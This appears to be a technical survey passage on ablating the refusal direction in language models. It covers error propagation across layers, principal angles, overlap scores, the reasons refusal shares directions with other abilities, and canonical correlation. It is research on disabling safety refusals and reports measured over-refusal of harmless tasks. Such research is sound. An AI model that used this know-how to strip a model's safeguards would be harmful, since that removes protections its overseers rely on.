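Researchers often remove a direction at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies a behaviour other than refusal, removes one direction at all 80 layers of a model for this reason. Removing r twice in a row has the same effect as removing it once. But each layer between removals computes its output from an altered activation, so the output may be wrong in directions other than r. If the layer writes something useful along r, the next removal deletes that as well.

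A model that can recover from one disturbance may not recover from one at every layer. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model has 32 layers and each one shrinks any existing error by a fifth. A single error of size 1 at the start shrinks to less than 0.001 by the end. If every layer also adds a new error of size 1, the total settles at about 5. If each layer instead enlarges the existing error by 5%, the single error grows to 4.8 and the repeated ones add up to about 75. These totals assume that all the errors point the same way, and real ones will partly cancel.

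Khemais leaves open whether errors grow or shrink in practice, because each layer's normalisation can reduce an error and its other operations can enlarge it. Some experiments found strong recovery. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), researchers took the part of the activation in a narrow subspace close to the model's prediction and rotated it once by about 100°. In seven standard dense models, it was back within 2° of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Recovery was weaker in the other models, and GPT-OSS 120B was still as much as 30° off on a more varied set of prompts. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector at one layer, and it also faded over the following layers.

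Vardhan and Teja found the opposite, that disturbances grew as they passed through the model. They disturbed the activations by a distance of 5 at each layer from 8 to 15 of a 24-layer model. Turning the activations left them 35.9 away from their original values at layer 15 and 123.8 away at the last layer. The repeated disturbances can explain some of the growth up to layer 15, but not the growth afterwards, when no more were added. These are absolute distances, so they would overstate the growth if the activations also got longer. The disturbances also went in random directions throughout the space, and a model may be better at restoring the narrow subspace that its prediction depends on.

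Adjacent layers can partly undo each other's work, which could complicate removing a direction or help the model recover afterwards. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this in five of seven model families. The contributions of consecutive layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and the second layer adjusted the strength of its correction to the strength of the first layer's contribution. A component along r at one layer may therefore be temporary, and deleting it may also change the next layer's correction.

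Corrections were most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, these tokens often had more than 11 corrections each, compared with fewer than 8 for words like "sustainability". This could make arithmetic unusually sensitive to repeated removal, but counting corrections doesn't test that.

As a control, *From Behavior to Mechanism* also removed a random direction. This changed 42 of 50 texts in one test and 44 of 50 in another, but did not affect the behaviour under study.

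### Principal angles and the overlap score

Arithmetic probably depends on many directions. The directions that carry the information a model uses for a task form a capability subspace, which researchers estimate from the model's activations on that task. To compare this subspace with the one an ablation removes, they need a measure of the angle between subspaces.

Let B be a matrix whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors that span the removed subspace. Removing this subspace turns a vector x into x − BB'x, where B' is the transpose of B. This removes a share |B'x|²/|x|² of x's squared length. With a single direction r, that share is the squared cosine of the angle between r and x.

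Principal angles describe how the two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. They can be computed directly, because their cosines are the singular values of B'C, the amounts by which that matrix stretches vectors along its main axes.

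For instance, suppose the removed subspace is a floor spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the capability subspace is a ramp spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then B'C has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The principal angles are 0°, for the edge where the ramp meets the floor, and about 53°, for the ramp's slope.

The overlap score is the mean of the squared cosines of the principal angles, which here is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare behaviours such as different kinds of refusal. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare changes in a model's weights.

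Ablating the floor removes all of a vector that lies along the edge of the ramp and 36% of the squared length of one that lies along the slope. The average of these losses is 68%, the same as the score. For any two subspaces of equal dimension, the score is the average share of squared length that vectors in the capability subspace lose, provided that they point in all its directions equally often. Real activations aren't spread this evenly, so a task that relies mostly on the shared edge would lose more than 68%.

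Averaging can also hide a serious overlap. Two 10-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal have a score of 0.1, and ablation completely destroys that direction of the capability subspace. Two subspaces whose principal cosines are all 0.32 have the same score, but ablation only slightly weakens each of the ten directions.

When the two subspaces have different dimensions, Sharma et al. and Ponkshe et al. normalize the overlap score by the smaller dimension. A single refusal direction that lies wholly inside a 10-dimensional capability subspace then scores 1, even though projecting it out removes only a tenth of the squared length of vectors spread evenly over that subspace. The individual angles and the dimensions are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

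### Overlap by chance

Random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in 4,096 dimensions they average 1/4,096. The cosine between two random directions behaves like a single unsquared component, so it averages zero and its typical size is √(1/4,096), or about 0.016.

Ponkshe and colleagues give the expected overlap score for two random subspaces as the larger subspace's dimension divided by the dimension of the whole space. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions would score 2/4,096 on average, or about 0.0005. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a chance level of 0.00078 for 4-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, confirmed by simulation. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average principal angle of about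 88.7° for random low-dimensional subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. Two directions 80° apart are much more closely aligned than chance, because their cosine of 0.17 is about 11 times the typical value for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat because activations don't spread evenly over the space. Patrawala and colleagues compared their cosines with two chance baselines. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. When they drew the two vectors independently from the actual outputs of the two layers, a typical correction, with a cosine of −0.1 or stronger, was only about three standard deviations from zero. Cosines between unrelated vectors from a real model can therefore be at least twice as large as those between random vectors. A fairer test of whether refusal shares something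 special with arithmetic would compare their overlap with the overlap between refusal and other tasks in the same model.

Estimation errors make directions look more orthogonal than they are. *From Behavior to Mechanism* estimated one direction from each half of the data. With a difference of means, the two estimates had a cosine of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each estimate has a cosine of about √0.82 = 0.91 with the true direction, so a measured cosine with some third direction would be about 9% too low. With a regression-based method, the two estimates had a cosine of only 0.29. By the same calculation, a measured cosine would be about 46% too low, and a squared cosine about 70% too low.

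### Refusal and unanswerable questions

Language models often answer questions that have no answer, such as what the cotangent of −540° is, which is undefined. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, asked whether a model recognises such questions along the same direction that makes it refuse harmful ones. They tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics and code, giving 22 combinations of model and subject.

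The recognition direction is the difference between the mean activations on unanswerable and answerable questions, after removing the 100 directions along which activations on answerable questions varied most. It ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one 94% of the time on average. Its cosine with the refusal direction averaged only 0.087, but that was 2 to 13 times the random baseline, depending on the model and subject.

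A task may use more than one direction, so Du and Hu also built 10-dimensional subspaces for unanswerable questions in two of the models. They measured how much of the refusal direction lay in each one, and the smallest angle between it and a 10-dimensional refusal subspace:

| Model and subject | Share of refusal direction inside | Chance share | Smallest principal angle | Its cosine | Cosine for random subspaces |
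|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 2.9% | 0.24% | 77.2° | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 2.5% | 0.24% | 79.4° | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 2.4% | 0.20% | 79.0° | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, code | 3.9% | 0.20% | 74.1° | 0.27 | 0.08 |

At least 96% of the refusal direction's squared length therefore lay outside the subspace in every case, but the share inside was 10 to 20 times what would be expected by chance. The random cosines in the last column are well above 0.016 because the smallest principal angle comes from the best match among many directions. Comparing the measured cosine with that of two single random directions would exaggerate the overlap.

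A share of 3.9% can still matter because it is a squared quantity. Its square root is about 0.2, so the direction in the subspace that best matches refusal has a cosine of 0.2 with it. The worked example had the same cosine, and ablation there took 0.02 from one reading and 1.00 from another. Whether removing refusal would impair the recognition of unanswerable questions depends on which directions later layers read and on how large the refusal component is when the model sees such questions, neither of which can be determined from the angles.

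Du and Hu measured the cosine of 0.087 after removing 100 directions from the activations. Without that step, the average cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for Gemma-3-4B on code. They attribute most of this larger overlap to topic, format and sentence structure, which influence both directions. Excluding these makes sense for their question, which is whether recognising an impossible problem contributes to refusal. But ablation acts on the whole activation, so the cosine in the full space is more relevant for predicting damage. At a cosine of 0.781, projecting out the refusal direction would remove 61% of the squared length of the activation difference between unanswerable and answerable questions.

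Sharma and colleagues also found that the measured overlap depends on how the activations are prepared. Overlap between kinds of refusal was high in the raw activations, but ranged from low to high after they removed the two directions most correlated with the model's decision to refuse or comply. They used the subspaces with those directions removed to study what the behaviours share, but projected out the raw subspaces in their interventions.

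Du and Hu's evidence that recognition is mostly separate from refusal includes interventions as well as angles. Adding the recognition direction made models more likely to treat a question as invalid, and subtracting it made them less likely to, though the effect varied between models and subjects. In Mistral-7B, these effects exceeded those of a random direction by 33 to 44 percentage points. Explicit refusals such as "I cannot answer" hardly changed. The low cosine between the recognition and refusal directions was mostly present before the models were trained to follow instructions, and that training changed it by at most 0.11 across six pairs of models.

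The random directions in this experiment also caused harm. At one fairly high strength, they made the output degenerate into repetition or gibberish in 4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 20% to 33% for the other three models. A large enough disturbance in any direction can damage a model, and we can't predict that kind of damage by measuring overlap with a particular ability.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

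An angle between two directions also depends on how the model scales its coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. A model could store every vector with its first coordinate doubled, halve that coordinate whenever a component reads it, and give exactly the same answers.

The gains in RMSNorm have a similar effect in real models. A component that reads along w after the gains are applied reads the residual stream along a different direction, which is w with each coordinate multiplied by the corresponding gain. The relevant angle for ablation is between r and this adjusted direction.

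Rescaling also changes what ablation does. In the first version of the model, projecting out (1, 1) leaves (1, −1) untouched. In the second, projecting out (2, 1) turns (2, −1) into (0.8, −1.6), removing 36% of its squared length. So the two versions behave differently after ablation, even though they behaved identically before it. Measuring the angle between the two directions in the coordinates where the ablation takes place can reveal this difference. Canonical correlation is the highest correlation across inputs between a combination of one group of variables and a combination of another. It is the same in both versions, so it cannot reveal the difference.

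## Why refusal and general abilities share directions

Refusing a dangerous request and solving an arithmetic problem seem to have little in common, yet the directions for refusal and for other tasks often overlap more than chance would predict. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The estimated direction may contain more than refusal, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic, style and format.
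- The model may have too few dimensions to give every feature its own, so unrelated features overlap. This is called superposition.
- Refusing may use general computations, such as understanding a request, judging whether a claim is true and noticing that the answer is unknown.
- Safety training may have changed directions that already had a strong effect on behaviour.

More than one of these can be true of the same model, but they predict different kinds of damage:

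| Explanation | Abilities that ablation should harm | Effect of a better estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated estimate | Those that resemble the harmful prompts in topic or format | Most of the damage disappears |
| Superposition | Many unrelated abilities, each very slightly | A small, widespread loss remains |
| Shared computations | Those close to refusal, such as rejecting a false premise | The damage to these abilities remains |
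| Influential directions | Many abilities at once | The damage remains, and the same ablation also harms the model as it was before safety training |

### What else the estimate contains

A difference of means includes every average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that refusal lies along (1, 0, 0) and chemistry along (0, 1, 0), so they don't overlap. If harmful prompts average 4 more along refusal and 2 more along chemistry, the difference is (4, 2, 0), or about (0.89, 0.45, 0) when scaled to length 1. Projecting this direction out turns a pure chemistry activation, (0, 1, 0), into (−0.4, 0.8, 0). The activation loses 20% of its squared length and gains a negative refusal component.

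In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report evidence of such contamination in Gemma 2 9B. They estimated one direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, which is close to the usual method. They estimated another by comparing harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The two directions would agree if both captured only refusal, but their cosine was about 0.10. Noise can't explain this, because repeated estimates had an average cosine of 0.92 for the first direction and 0.77 for the second.

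Comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered gave a direction with a cosine of 0.47 with the usual refusal direction. The usual direction therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the prompts are harmful, as well as on whether the model refuses them.

Topic alone is a less likely explanation. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts behind 11 kinds of refusal by subject and found that every kind covered many subjects. They then rewrote sets of 32 prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and steered the model with the resulting directions. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests for something the model can't do, the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three raised the number of safety-style refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could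 be chance, and two didn't move the refusals towards the intended style at all.

Du and Hu's work on unanswerable questions also fits the contamination explanation, because most of the overlap with refusal disappeared after they removed the main directions of ordinary variation. But those directions could also have carried something that both refusal and recognizing unanswerable questions depend on, so removing them could have hidden a real connection.

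### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions have to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones as orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

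The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout for one feature also picks up part of the others. Interference is uncommon when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. A network can also filter out much of it with a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The benefit of storing more features can then outweigh the errors.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. They could stand for refusal at (1, 0), arithmetic at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). An activation that contains only arithmetic has a dot product of 1 with the arithmetic direction and −0.5 with each of the other two. ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so the network recovers the arithmetic perfectly.

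Projecting out the refusal direction changes the arithmetic activation to (0, 0.87), whose component along the arithmetic direction is 0.75. This is a quarter less than before, although arithmetic has nothing to do with refusal. The loss is worse for an arithmetic problem written in French, because the arithmetic and French features add up to (−1, 0), which lies wholly along the refusal axis. The projection reduces the component along each feature's direction from 0.5 to zero.

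Real models have far more room. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the overlap, known as the Welch bound. If d features share m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least this size:

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015, roughly the typical cosine between two random directions. Adding more features barely raises it, because it never exceeds 1/√4,096, or about 0.0156.

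The likely damage is correspondingly small. If the 40,960 directions are spread as evenly as possible and refusal is one of them, its squared cosines with the others add up to 9. Removing it therefore takes away an average of 0.02% of each other feature's squared length. These small losses can add up when many features are active at once, but they partly cancel if the overlaps have different signs.

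Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, but it doesn't require a cosine of 0.2 between refusal and any particular ability. Something else would have to make those two directions unusually close. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model has to recognise harmful requests in order to refuse them. If it used the same direction for both, ablating that direction would damage its ability to recognise harm as well as to refuse.

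Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations on these requests mostly resembled those on other requests that were also harmful or also harmless, respectively. At the last token of the formatting after the request, they mostly resembled those on other requests that got the same response. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal slightly later.

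The researchers estimated a harmfulness direction at the earlier token position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. That low value could partly result from comparing different token positions, so the steering experiments are more informative. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

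Zhao and colleagues then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. They conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of harm.

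Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to make the model answer "Certainly", as if it now classified them as harmful. This effect makes more sense if the direction influences whether the model says yes or no in general than if it controls only refusals. A model needs to say no in many tasks unrelated to safety, such as correcting a false premise, so this broader influence would be a reason for refusal and other abilities to share a direction.

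If harm recognition is separate from refusal, it should survive when the refusal direction is ablated. It largely did in the Llama model Kabir and Tiganj tested, but less clearly in their Qwen model. The separation may be less complete in some models, or the refusal direction estimated for Qwen may have included more of the harmfulness representation.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

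Models also decline questions they can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set had the same topic and nearly the same wording. For example, one might ask for information about an invented person, which the model can't know, and another for private information about a real person, which it shouldn't give. Each of these two prompts was paired with one that the model should answer.

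The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets of four prompts in which all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the matching answerable prompts from the average on the refused prompts. This removes much of the difference in topic and format that distorts the usual estimate.

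The two refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Projecting out the safety direction at that layer would remove 49% to 63% of the squared length of the ignorance direction, and less at other layers.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also distinguished ignorance refusals from their matching prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on ignorance refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while ignorance refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer.

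Son and colleagues also looked at which words the directions favour in the last layer of one model. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability and uncertainty from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They therefore propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

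Du and Hu found little overlap between refusal and the recognition of unanswerable questions, but they compared kinds of question, whereas Son and colleagues compared questions that the models refused with questions that they answered. The two results are compatible if noticing a problem is mostly separate from refusal, but many different problems can trigger the same response of declining to answer.

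The directions for some kinds of declining seem to overlap less. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated directions in Qwen3-4B for declining ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and unsafe requests. The directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of only 0.163 at the layers where each worked best. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model decline fewer questions beyond its knowledge but had almost no effect on safety refusals.

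### Several refusal directions with a shared core

Joad and colleagues compared a wider range of refusals. Their 11 categories included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests with missing information, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. It ranged from −0.06, for missing information and harmless requests that look dangerous, to 0.92, for hate speech and crime.

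A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than it looks, because ten of the 11 directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start at the harmless corner are then 60° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal share nothing. Son and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own matching prompts.

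The interventions are better evidence that the directions overlap but also differ. Strong steering along almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. In Gemma, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that cited the model's limitations. Ablating a safety direction in the same model left at most 15% of refusals in each safety and content category, but between 34% and 45% in the four categories about missing information or abilities.

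Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features to find what the directions share. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features, about 5% of the total, appeared on all 11 lists. Random lists would have almost none in common.

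The researchers describe these features as a shared core and say that other features determine the style or subject of each refusal. But the size of the core is uncertain, because the shared pool of harmless prompts could put the same features on many lists, and a list of 1,000 may include features that barely distinguish the two groups.

Some of the refusal features may also have other uses. GPT-4 labelled each feature by reading the prompts that activated it most. Across all the data, it labelled one feature as detecting requests that depend on missing or external content. Within the crime category, it labelled the same feature as detecting requests for malware and personal information. If both labels are right, removing this feature could affect how the model handles requests with a missing attachment as well as requests for malware. But the labels are based on GPT-4's reading of a small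 number of prompts, so they don't show what the feature does.

### Wrongful refusals

A model may refuse to translate a violent sentence or classify its sentiment, even though the task itself is harmless. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, estimated separate refusal directions for different tasks and asked how well a single direction could represent them:

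| Model | Share of harmful-request refusals captured | Share of wrongful refusals captured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Wrongful refusals therefore occupied more dimensions in all three models, but the gap was large only in Llama. Small samples may exaggerate the gap, because some tasks produced fewer than 20 wrongful refusals, and noisy estimates point in more varied directions than accurate ones.

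In Llama, activations for wrongful refusals lay close to those for successful answers on the same task and did not form a separate group. A direction estimated from wrongful refusals could therefore easily include information about the task. Ablating the direction for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 65% to 20%, and wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%. So a single direction can affect both kinds of refusal, even if it represents wrongful refusals poorly.

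Maskey and colleagues found a cosine of 0.67 between the directions for the two kinds of refusal in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3, much higher than the 0.10 that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma 2. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Many of the harmless tasks in Maskey and colleagues' study contained harmful text, so both of their directions could include a response to that text, which would make the high cosines another example of contamination.

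### Directions that already had a strong effect

Safety training could also create overlap by building on directions that already influence much of what the model does. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each quantity in proportion to its effect on the error. Suppose moving an activation by 1 along direction a raises the probability score for a refusal by 10, while the same movement along direction b raises it by 1. A training step then moves the activation ten times as far along a as along b. Each unit of movement along a also has ten times the effect, so a contributes about 99% of the change in the score.

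If direction a already affected the tone or content of many answers, refusal would now depend on it too. Removing it would disturb those answers, even if the researchers had estimated the refusal direction perfectly. Another direction that strongly affects the output would be a fairer control than a random one, because most random directions have little influence.

Some evidence suggests that refusal directions exist before safety training. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models, which have had no chat training, already refuse a substantial number of requests. Refusal directions from the chat models also worked in the base models. These findings suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism, but they don't show that the mechanism was important for other abilities.

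Son and colleagues provide indirect evidence that training in refusal can affect general abilities. They trained models to refuse unsafe requests, to admit ignorance, or both, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K:

| Model and test | Original | Safety only | Ignorance, then safety | Safety, then ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 62.9 | 57.4 | 61.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 50.3 | 66.6 | 35.3 |
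| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 69.0 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 62.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 71.2 | 56.7 | 69.6 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 47.6 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 45.3 |

Safety training alone lowered MMLU scores in all three models but raised GSM8K scores in two. Llama scored 61.8 on MMLU when safety training came last, but 46.6 when it came first. The version with safety training first also refused 74.8% of the harmless prompts in a separate test, so it may have refused many MMLU questions that it could have answered.

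These results concern adding refusal, and they don't identify which directions changed. A more direct test would ablate a chat model's refusal direction in the corresponding base model and measure the loss. A large loss would mean that the direction already supported general abilities before safety training. Researchers can also examine how training changes the weights ("Whether safety occupies a subspace of its own").

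### Is the damage an artefact?

If the damage comes from a contaminated estimate of the refusal direction, removing a more precisely estimated direction should stop refusals without harming other abilities. But if refusal shares computations with those abilities, even a precise estimate can't avoid all of the damage.

Part of the case for an artefact is that some overlaps are larger than superposition requires. In one small model, a raw refusal direction had cosines of about 0.2 in magnitude with directions for logic and coding. Ablating it would remove about 4% of the squared length of those directions, compared with 0.02% in the calculation for evenly spread features.

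GPT-OSS-20B provides more direct evidence that the choice of estimate matters. Researchers estimated its refusal direction in two ways, and removing only one of the estimates often left outputs unfinished. At least some of the damage from the worse estimate was therefore unnecessary for removing refusals.

Yamaguchi and colleagues lean towards an intrinsic cause. They interpret their reasoning models' losses in mathematics and science as a sign of "partial entanglement" between refusal and general abilities. Their benchmark results are also compatible with contamination, because they tested only one estimate of the refusal direction per model. They used the better GPT-OSS-20B estimate for these tests, so avoiding unfinished outputs evidently didn't guarantee that a model would keep all of its abilities.

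Defenders of the intrinsic view can also point out that some benchmarks reward the behaviour that ablation removes. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines the other 30. If a test gives one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, the model scores 50. If ablation removes only its tendency to decline, and it answers those 30 questions wrongly, its score falls to 20. On a test that counts only correct answers, it would score 60 before and after ablation.

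Refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety overlap, and Son and colleagues expect that intervening along a general refusal direction may affect both. The drops in TruthfulQA scores could have a similar cause, since models score well on that test by rejecting misconceptions. If a model uses the same direction to reject a false premise and to refuse a request, estimating that direction more precisely would not prevent such losses.

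This argument is much weaker for arithmetic, where a model rarely has reason to decline. One conjecture is that a general tendency to reject things matters for arithmetic too, because reasoning models have to reject their own mistaken steps. Fafuła's ablated models used fewer words of doubt when criticising their decisions, which is consistent with this.

An experiment could test whether contamination explains the damage by estimating two refusal directions in the same model, one from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and one from closely matched prompts, then ablating each one enough to reduce refusals by the same amount. Any loss that occurred only with the first direction would be an artefact of the prompts used to estimate it. If ablating the second direction still reduced arithmetic accuracy, and did so more than ablating equally influential directions unrelated to refusal, contamination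 would no longer be a good explanation.

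## Canonical correlation analysis as a measure of overlap

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures whether the components of a model's activations in the refusal and capability subspaces vary together from one prompt to the next. Principal angles don't measure this, because they depend only on how the two subspaces lie in activation space. The American statistician Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936, and *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) traces the underlying geometry back to Camille Jordan in 1875. Neuroscientists use CCA to link brain activity with behaviour, and ecologists use it to relate the traits of species to their habitats.

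### How the method works

Suppose a researcher has estimated a refusal subspace with p dimensions and an arithmetic subspace with q dimensions. The researcher runs n prompts through the model and records each activation's coordinates in both subspaces. Each activation's p refusal coordinates form a row of table X, and its q arithmetic coordinates form the corresponding row of table Y. The researcher then subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

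A list of weights, a, turns each row of X into a single number, the weighted sum of its coordinates. This gives a list of n numbers, Xa, one for each prompt. Another list of weights, b, does the same for Y. CCA finds the a and b that give Xa and Yb the highest possible correlation, which is the first canonical correlation. It then finds the most correlated Xa and Yb among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. Canonical correlations run from 0 to 1, because reversing the signs of one list of weights makes any negative correlation positive.

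The calculation uses three covariance matrices. Cxx contains the variances of the refusal coordinates and their covariances with each other, Cyy contains the same for the arithmetic coordinates, and Cxy contains the covariance of each refusal coordinate with each arithmetic coordinate. The correlation to maximise is

ρ = a'Cxy b / √((a'Cxx a)(b'Cyy b))

where a' is the transpose of a. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, solve this by a change of variables. If a = Cxx^(−1/2) u and b = Cyy^(−1/2) v, the denominator becomes the length of u times the length of v, and the numerator becomes u'Mv, where

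M = Cxx^(−1/2) Cxy Cyy^(−1/2)

The canonical correlations are the singular values of M, from largest to smallest, and the singular vectors give the weights. Statisticians call the multiplication by Cxx^(−1/2) whitening. It mixes and rescales the coordinates so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.

For example, suppose one refusal coordinate has variance 1 and two uncorrelated arithmetic coordinates have variances 1 and 4. Their covariances with the refusal coordinate are 0.3 and 0.8. Whitening divides each covariance by the standard deviations of the two coordinates involved, so M = (0.3, 0.4). Its only singular value is its length, 0.5. Neither arithmetic coordinate has a correlation above 0.4 with refusal, but 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second has a correlation of 0.5.

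### Why correlation differs from angle

Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that a canonical correlation is also the cosine of a principal angle, but in a different space from activation space. Each column of X contains n numbers, one per prompt, so it is a vector in an n-dimensional space. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces that the columns of X and Y span in that space. They would match the cosines in activation space if activations varied equally in every direction, but real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

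Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes refusal, the second encodes arithmetic, and the two are equal on every prompt, as in (1, 1), (3, 3) and (−2, −2). The two axes are orthogonal, but their canonical correlation is 1. Projecting out the refusal axis leaves (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, −2). A component that reads along the arithmetic axis gets the same values as before, apart from any rescaling by normalisation, so removing refusal can leave arithmetic undamaged even when the two are perfectly correlated.

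Removing a refusal direction can also cause damage when the canonical correlation is zero. Suppose refusal lies along u = (1, 0) and a later component reads along v = (0.6, 0.8), about 53° away. Across the prompts, both activation coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.75. The covariance between the coordinate along u and the reading along v is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, so the canonical correlation is zero. Projecting out u still changes the reading whenever the first coordinate isn't zero. For the activation (1, −0.75), the reading falls from 0 to −0.6.

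Before ablation, the refusal component tends to cancel part of what the second coordinate adds to the reading. Ablation does considerable damage by removing that cancellation. The variance of the reading rises from 0.28 to 0.64, and the additional 0.36 is uncorrelated with the original reading, so more than half of the variance that the later component now receives is noise.

The angle is therefore the more direct guide to damage, since its cosine appears in the formula for the loss. Correlation is more useful for detecting redundancy. If the removed component was strongly correlated with coordinates that remain, the model may still have the information in those coordinates. A high correlation also means that the two subspaces may be hard to estimate separately, because a probe for one quantity tends to detect another that changes with it.

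### How the correlations can mislead

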